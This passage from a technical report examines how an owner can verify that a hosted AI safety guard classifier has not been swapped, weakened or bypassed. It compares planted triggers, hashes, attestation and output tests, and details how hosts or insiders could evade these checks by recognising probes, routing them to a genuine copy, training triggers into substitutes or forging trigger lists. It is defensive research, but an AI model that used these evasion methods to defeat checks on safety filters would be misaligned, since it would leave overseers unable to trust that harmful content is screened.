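However, the result identifies a family of guards, not an exact set of weights. Yang and colleagues score each system from 0 to 1 by how closely its refusals match those of the guard they are looking for, and count anything above 0.5 as a match. Two guards from the Aegis series, which NVIDIA's researchers had fine-tuned from the first Llama Guard, scored 1.00 and 0.81 in a test for Llama Guard in front of the chatbot. Yang and colleagues count these as correct because they also wanted to find derivatives. An owner could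 not tell from such a match whether a host had fine-tuned the guard. In one test of guards that screen replies, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.44 when they were looking for Llama Guard 2, so closely related versions can come near the cut-off.

They did not test proprietary guards or simple rule-based filters. They also warn that attackers could identify a guard and then choose an attack suited to it. Planted triggers avoid some of that risk, because the owner can check for them without publishing anything about how the guard behaves on other text.

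### Comparing the methods

The table lists the methods for a guard hosted by another company. The evidence for most entries comes from tests on image classifiers or general-purpose language models. "Text only" means the verifier can send inputs and see the resulting labels or replies.

| Method | Access needed | Changes detected | Changes missed | False alarms | Cost | After an authorised update |
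|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent triggers | Text only | Another model, a disconnected guard, or diverted traffic if there are enough probes | Often light fine-tuning, compression or a moved threshold | Few, if the owner tests the strings first | Minutes of training, then tens of requests per test | The owner counts the survivors or plants new triggers |
| Fragile inputs | Text only | Many changes to the weights, and a moved threshold | Some small edits | Likely when the hardware changes | Minutes to hours of searching, then tens of requests per test | The owner has to find new inputs |
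| Exact weight hashes | The weight file | Any change to the file | Changes outside the file, or a host that runs a different file | None from noise | Seconds per check | The owner signs a new digest |
| Tolerant weight hashes | The weight file | Unrelated models | Small targeted edits and some retraining | Possible after heavy pruning | One pass through the file | The old digest may still match, so it cannot identify the version |
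| Attestation | A signed report from the host's hardware | Changes to any software, weights or settings that the report covers | Traffic sent elsewhere, faults in approved software, forged reports | Few, if the list of approved versions is current | Usually 1–15% of throughput | The owner approves new measurements |
| Activation hashes | The host's cooperation, plus a copy of the guard or a trained checker | Another model, a changed prompt, some changes in precision | Slight fine-tuning, and edits after the recorded layer unless the verifier compares verdicts | None in TOPLOC's tests; 3–4% of single answers with SVIP | With TOPLOC, 258 bytes per proof and a rerun of the requests checked | TOPLOC's verifier loads the new weights; SVIP needs retraining |
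| Output tests | Text only, plus a trusted reference | Another model, and sometimes compression or changed settings | Often compressed copies and small shares of diverted traffic | Common when settings or hardware differ | Under five cents for a 250-request chatbot audit | The verifier collects new reference answers |

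## Whether attackers can preserve, copy or forge triggers

Most published attacks on fingerprints are meant to help someone running a stolen chatbot make its fingerprint check fail. Someone who has tampered with a safety classifier needs the check to pass, so many of these attacks would reveal the tampering.

A tamperer has four ways to pass the test. They can change the genuine guard without breaking its triggers, send the probes to an untouched copy, learn the triggers and train them into a substitute, or claim afterwards that the owner had registered different triggers.

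### Removal attacks seen from the other side

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten fingerprinting schemes for generative language models, including Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and FPEdit. They assumed the attacker is a host that can change the model's weights. The host knows how the owner makes fingerprints but not the owner's secret choices, and it has no other model of the same quality. It must make the fingerprints fail while still giving customers useful answers.

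The attacks stopped 100% of fingerprints from verifying in eight of the schemes, 94% in a ninth and 65% in the last, which hides a statistical pattern in the model's answers on a subject such as health care. The models had roughly one or eight billion parameters and mostly kept at least 90% of their performance on standard benchmarks. Some of the success rates depend on how strictly the owner checks the reply. The success rate against FPEdit fell from 100% to about 90% when the owner accepted the expected word anywhere in the reply.

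The host suppressed the expected reply for six of the schemes. Suppressing a guard's expected reply would only expose the host, so these results do not undermine the use of triggers as tamper evidence.

Three other schemes use triggers that look like random characters. For these, the host refused any prompt to which a small language model assigned a very low probability. A chatbot that refuses to answer fails an ownership test. But a guard is expected to block its triggers, so a wrapper that rejected all improbable text would pass the test on all 20 strings even with the guard switched off. Near-miss controls would detect this wrapper.

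The same experiments show that a host can easily recognise a probe. Nasery and colleagues compared 128 of the random-looking triggers with real requests from chatbot users, and the improbability score separated the two groups almost perfectly. They also found that most fingerprinted chatbots are unusually confident when reciting memorised replies. Confidence is a weaker clue in a guard because guards are also confident about plainly harmful requests. A confident "unsafe" for a meaningless string would still look odd, though. A thief uses such clues to make a probe fail, while a tamperer can use them to return the answer the probe is checking for.

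### Changing the guard without losing its triggers

An attacker's easiest approach is to alter the genuine guard and hope that its triggers survive, as they usually do after compression or gentle fine-tuning. This requires no knowledge of the triggers, but an insider who has the list can test each altered guard before deploying it and discard any that would fail.

The hidden set of harmful prompts and the fragile strings are the main defences, but a very large set of triggers would also help. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* reports planting up to 24,576 triggers in Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. Here too, larger sets survived fine-tuning less well. Just over 60% of a set of 8,192 triggers still worked after fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions.

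A loss of nearly 40% is a drawback for proving ownership, but it makes tampering much easier to see. If a verifier sent 70 strings from such a set to a guard that someone had fine-tuned in the same way, about 28 would fail, far more than the four that set off the alarm. An owner could even choose triggers that break easily. Of 1,024 English questions with randomly chosen answers, only 8.9% produced the planted answer after fine-tuning when the researchers had planted them gently, to protect the model's other abilities. (Some of those triggers may never have worked well, because the researchers counted survivors as a share of all the triggers they had planted.)

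A large set of triggers requires more training and more checking for misactivation, and weak triggers may also fail after an authorised update. A large set would not stop an attacker who makes a small, narrow change, such as teaching the classifier to pass text with one secret phrase, or an insider who can test every trigger string in advance.

### Sending probes to a genuine copy

A host that keeps the original guard can run a different one for customers and use the original only to answer probes. Cai and colleagues call this benchmark evasion, because an auditor's standard questions are the easiest to recognise. The host can match incoming text against known questions, then return a new or stored answer from the original guard. It can also return the original's token probabilities, so requesting more informative output does not help the auditor once the host has recognised the probe.

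A careless operator could do something similar by accident. If its software stores verdicts to save computation and someone then replaces the guard, the software will keep returning the stored "unsafe" verdict for every trigger the verifier has sent before.

Hoque and colleagues also tested how well a host could recognise the fragile inputs from the five methods they compared on image classifiers. The table shows the average share of these inputs their detectors caught.

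| What the host knows | Fragile inputs recognised | Ordinary images wrongly picked out |
|---|---|---|
| Which method the owner uses | 96–100% | 0–5% |
| Only that it is one of the five | 91–100% | 3% |
| The other four methods, but not the owner's | 98–100% for three methods, about 66% and 54% for the others | 3–4% |

The host can make its own inputs using the owner's method and train a detector on them, so it does not need to have seen the owner's actual inputs.

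The researchers also proved that any input that is more sensitive than ordinary ones is to some extent recognisable. Let Δ be the difference between the chance that a modification changes the label of a fragile input and the chance that it changes the label of an ordinary one. The best possible detector then has a balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on fragile and ordinary inputs, of at least

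(1 + |Δ|) / 2

Inputs from the most sensitive method changed label 49% of the time, compared with 7% for ordinary images. A host could make its own modified model and treat every image whose label changes as a probe. This would catch 49% of the probes and pass 93% of ordinary images, for a balanced accuracy of 71%. The trained detectors did much better because they also used other clues.

Fragile inputs can be worse than ordinary images at revealing tampering if the host can recognise them. Suppose a host recognises 98% of fragile inputs and mistakes 5% of ordinary images for fragile ones. A fragile input with a 49% chance of changing its label would then reveal tampering only about 1% of the time (0.02 × 0.49), so a verifier would need 305 of them for a 95% chance of detection. With ordinary images, which change labels 7% of the time, 44 would be enough. Hoque and colleagues found that when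 the host knew the owner's method, all five kinds of fragile input needed more queries than ordinary images did.

They did not test planted triggers or text. A planted trigger does not have to be near a decision boundary, so the theorem applies less to it, but a string of random characters is easy to recognise by its appearance. The guard's owner should assume that a determined host can recognise all 20 strings in the running example.

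Routing suspected probes to the original guard adds little computation. Suppose a provider runs a guard with an eighth of the original's parameters on all traffic, and also sends anything that resembles a probe to the original. If 3.3% of ordinary requests resemble probes, the provider still saves about 84% of the computation, compared with 87.5% without routing. The provider has to keep the original loaded on at least one machine, which may deter a small provider but not someone who wants to let harmful text through.

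### Making probes look like ordinary requests

Natural wording removes the most obvious sign that an input is a trigger. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* therefore recommends ordinary English questions, but reports that pairing more than 256 of them with random answers damaged the model. Choosing answers that were plausible but unlikely under the original model avoided the damage. A guard's owner can't vary the answer, which must be "unsafe". The closest equivalent would be to choose harmless sentences that already get a moderate unsafe score, since the guard would need less training to flag them. But other guards would also be more likely to flag those sentences, so each one would be weaker evidence of identity.

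In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) show that triggers can consist entirely of ordinary questions with two possible answers, which resembles a guard's choice between safe and unsafe. They used 192 questions and edited a language model to change its answer to about half of them. The answers spell out the owner's identity in an error-correcting code, so it can be read even when some answers are wrong. The encoded identity survived every fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and merging test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

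The code groups the answers into 24 blocks of eight and still gives the right identity if up to eight blocks contain errors. That tolerance is useful for proving ownership but can hide tampering. A guard's owner could use the same kind of question but should count the individual wrong answers instead of decoding the full set.

An owner can also look for peculiarities that a model already has. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) asks chatbots about obscure facts and keeps the questions that the genuine model always answers the same way, including those it always gets wrong. The auditor can generate new questions whenever the old ones become known. Across 16 commercial models, the test caught all 155 substitutions that would save a provider money or cost it about the same, and it rejected no genuine model. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. A guard cannot answer factual questions, but its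 owner could look for harmless requests that it consistently flags and other guards do not. The owner would not need to plant these triggers.

A test needs more probes when they are less distinctive. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that uses the likelihood of a chatbot's replies. When a substitute handled 10% of requests, the test detected it between 33% and 100% of the time with 200 queries, depending on the model and the set of prompts. With planted triggers, 29 probes can be enough.

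Many tests for partial swaps also assume that the host treats probes and customers' requests alike. *IRIS*, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), estimates the fraction of requests that go to a cheaper model by sending one prompt many times. If the host recognises the repeated prompt and never sends it to the cheaper model, the estimate will be zero even if other customers' requests go there. Fang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their test and offer no security against a host that recognises every probe.

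A new account that sends 70 short messages at nine every morning looks like a verifier, whatever the messages contain. To hide the probes in ordinary traffic, the owner can ask a few real customers to send the strings among their own requests at irregular times. The customers have to cooperate and will get some unexpected refusals, which may matter if the host suspends accounts that often send disallowed text.

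The strongest defence against routing is to check real requests after the host has answered them. Customers keep the verdicts, and the owner later reruns a random sample of the requests on a trusted copy. The test uses real requests instead of triggers, so the host has no probes to recognise, but the owner needs customers' permission to read their requests. A host could still serve the sampled customers honestly and cheat the others, so the owner has to draw the sample from as many customers as possible.

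### How triggers leak

An attacker who learns the triggers can take minutes to train a substitute classifier to respond to them, then shut down the real one. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes the general problem that a provider can adjust a changed system until it gives the old answers to the probes a verifier is likely to use. Unlimited access to the service does not help a verifier who uses only those probes.

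The host sees every string the verifier sends, so *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* recommends assuming that a fingerprint becomes public, and useless, after one test. This assumption is realistic for a hostile host, particularly if the verifier sends the same 20 strings every day, but too pessimistic for an honest host, which has no reason to search its logs for triggers.

Insiders can learn the triggers without searching for them, because anyone who prepared the training data or can read it later has access to the strings and their labels. The owner may guard the final list carefully but forget that the training files contain a copy. Keeping those files away from the deployment team takes little effort, but at least one person on the training side will usually know the triggers.

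Hosts that run the same company's guard could also compare their copies to find triggers. Publishers of language models sometimes plant different triggers in each customer's copy to trace leaks. A group of hosts can then send each request to all their copies, and any disagreement suggests a trigger. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* counters this by giving each trigger to a random selection of copies. In simulations with three cooperating hosts, the owner could nearly always identify at least one of them if each copy carried about 500 triggers.

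A guard's verifier already knows which host it is testing, so it does not need different triggers to tell hosts apart. Giving every host the same guard makes it useless for attackers to compare guards across hosts, but a leak from one host then spoils the test for all of them.

### Recovering triggers from the weights

Until recently, people who searched a language model for an unknown trigger had little success. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a public competition in which the recovery methods did about as well as guessing sentences at random. Khilar describes a method that often finds the trigger in small models without running them.

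The method compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the model it started from and scores each token by how strongly the changes act on it. The score alone is almost useless, because harmless fine-tunes of the same model tend to change the scores of the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in several harmless fine-tunes. For all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, one of the trigger's tokens ranked first among about 50,000.

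To read a guard's triggers this way, a host would need the original model and a few clean fine-tunes of it, so a guard built from a private model is much safer than one built from a public model. The method finds one token of a phrase, and a host would have to find many more if the guard had 20 unrelated strings. Khilar tested models with under a billion parameters on an artificial task, and does not extend the results to much larger ones.

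A guard's owner could also hide benign triggers during training, using a technique that helps the attacker in Khilar's setting. When Khilar added a training penalty for the changes that reveal a trigger, the method failed on every model trained that way, while the backdoor still worked perfectly. This protection may not last, since the trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of those models and a better search might find it.

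Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviour by training a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't include the trigger, so the two models differ most on prompts that resemble it. The researchers rank 518 groups of everyday prompts by this difference and read the ones at the top.

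This points to a subject rather than an exact string. When the trigger was an obsessive message about Harry Potter, the ranking scored 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for a random order. When the trigger was a fixed tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. Meaningless strings have no subject, so they should be harder to find this way than natural sentences. But the two models differed far more on the tag itself than on ordinary prompts, by about 15 standard deviations. If triggers in a guard behave similarly, a host with the weights could recognise a probe when it arrives, even if its wording looks natural.

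Nobody has tried either method on a guard with benign triggers. Both are recent, and recovery will probably improve if an owner keeps a guard in service for years. The provider has the best chance of using them because it has the weights and plenty of time. An outside intruder would first have to copy the weights.

### Using each string once

If the verifier uses each trigger only once, the triggers a host has already seen will not help it pass later checks. A substitute model trained on old triggers will not have learned the new ones, a store of old verdicts will not cover them, and an employee who searches the logs will find only strings that the verifier will not use again. As with any secret set, the strings must not share a template.

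The method uses up strings quickly. A daily test with 70 probes needs 25,550 strings a year, slightly more than the 24,576 in the largest published set. With 20 probes a day, that set would last more than three years. An owner who retrains the guard every month needs only about 2,100 strings between updates for the 70-probe test, and can replace them with each update.

Even 2,100 triggers is a lot for a guard. The large set belonged to a chatbot with thousands of possible answers, whereas a guard's triggers all push it towards the same label. The chatbot's makers also limited the damage by pulling its weights back towards the original model's and mixing in ordinary text. Nobody has measured how many triggers a guard can learn before it starts blocking more ordinary requests, so the owner would have to plant them in batches and check the false-block rate after each one.

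Fresh strings do not protect against a host that recognises the type of string or can recover unused triggers from the weights. They also do not protect against an insider who has the whole list. Against these attackers, the owner has to use each trigger only once, word the triggers naturally, and keep part of the list elsewhere.

### Disputes over which triggers are genuine

A host that fails a test might claim that the verifier used the wrong strings. It could produce another list, say it was the one agreed at the handover, and show that its guard passes with that list. An insider who has replaced the guard could similarly put a new list in the company's records.

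Lists of this kind are easy to forge. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, call this an ambiguity attack. Without altering the weights of an image classifier that already contained an owner's triggers, they made a second set of images that passed the same test 100% of the time. This took 100 seconds, about 5% of the classifier's training time, and did not require the training data. After further training on a different set of photographs, 27.8% of the forged images still worked, compared with 25.0% of the genuine ones, so surviving further training does not show which set came first.

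Attackers can forge triggers because a classifier performs equally well whichever list of triggers someone presents. One proposed remedy is to build a model that works properly only with a secret "passport". That would be dangerous in a safety classifier, which has to keep working when somebody loses or removes the secret.

Forgery is even easier when the guard has only two labels. A substitute that flags 10% of meaningless strings will flag about 20 out of 200, and those 20 would look like a perfect set of triggers to anyone who had not seen the other 180.

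Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, found the same weakness in tests of whether someone trained an image classifier on a protected dataset. They forged marks for six schemes, on two datasets and two kinds of classifier. The forgeries looked different from the originals but gave statistical results at least as strong. They also prove that a test based only on a model's behaviour cannot distinguish two marks that produce the same behaviour. This is almost true by definition, but it means a better statistical test cannot solve the problem. Their forger starts by extracting the original mark from a published dataset, and a guard's owner would not provide such a dataset.

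The provider's version labels would not settle such a dispute. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of the configuration code that OpenAI returns with its answers. Over two months, the code changed for all six model names they followed, including those with a fixed date.

A cryptographic commitment made before the handover establishes which list of triggers came first. Hong and colleagues have the owner deposit the commitment's digest with a trusted timestamping service, so anyone can check the date. The commitment also protects an innocent host, because the owner cannot later pick strings that happen to make the host look guilty.

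Li, Liu and colleagues write that dataset owners seldom use timestamps because schemes such as blockchain registration are expensive and complicated. Hong and colleagues consider the cost negligible, since the owner registers a single hash once. Hong and colleagues are right about a hosted guard, where the owner and the host already have a contract and can attach the hash to it.

Single-use triggers need a separate commitment for each string, so that revealing one does not reveal the rest. At 32 bytes each, digests for 24,576 strings would take less than a megabyte. Each commitment needs its own random number, because otherwise a host could hash every odd-looking string in its logs and see which ones match a digest.

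A commitment proves that a list is old but not that the guard ever flagged the strings on it. An owner could register strings that never worked and later accuse the host of tampering. Storing the signed digest of the weight file alongside the commitment solves this. A neutral expert can then run the registered strings on the genuine file and see whether it flags them. This protects both the owner and the host, except against an insider who controls the list before registration and can add strings that the substitute will also flag.

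### Dividing the list among several people

The main protection against insiders is to divide the list of triggers between the security team and an outside auditor. If each holds 35 strings, a substitute classifier that an insider trains on the team's half will fail the auditor's test.

Each half is a weaker test than the full 70 strings. A test of 35 probes that raises an alarm at two misses catches a 10% diversion about 90% of the time instead of 95%, and an honest host sets off the alarm in about 5% of tests instead of 0.5%. The owner can avoid most of this loss by planting 70 strings for each holder, but this requires a larger set.

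The person who trains the guard can defeat the split because all the strings pass through the training data. To prevent this, an owner could have the auditor add its own strings in a final round of training on a computer that the rest of the staff cannot read. This would be a lot of work for a small company and would require trusting the auditor with the weights. Splitting also does not prevent routing, since a host that recognises probes by their appearance can route them no matter who sent them.

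The table applies the four approaches to the four kinds of operator or attacker from the start.

| | Change the guard and keep its triggers | Send probes to a genuine copy | Train the triggers into a substitute | Claim that other triggers were registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless operator | Likely to happen by accident. Hidden harmful prompts should reveal any serious loss of protection. | Possible by accident if software reuses stored verdicts. Single-use strings prevent this. | Possible by accident if it trains a new guard on its logs. Single-use strings prevent this. | No reason to try. |
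| Cost-cutting provider | Easy, for example by compressing the guard. Fragile strings help if the provider does not recognise them. | Feasible and cheap. Natural probes make it harder, and checking real requests afterwards is the best defence. | Feasible from logs, and perhaps from the weights. Single-use strings defeat copying from logs. | Feasible without a commitment. A timestamped one defeats it. |
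| Insider | Easy with the list, because the insider can test each altered guard first. A separately held set helps. | Easy with the list and control of routing. Only strings or checks unknown to the insider help. | Easy with the list. Split custody helps unless the insider also sees the training data. | Feasible for someone who controls the records. A commitment held outside the company defeats it, if the list was genuine when registered. |
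| Outside intruder | Requires access to the servers. Light changes may then pass the trigger test. | Requires control of the servers and a reliable way to recognise probes. Natural, single-use strings make this harder. | Requires stolen logs, a stolen list or triggers recovered from the weights. Replacing the strings after a break-in helps. | Little use, since an intruder has no agreement with the owner to dispute. |
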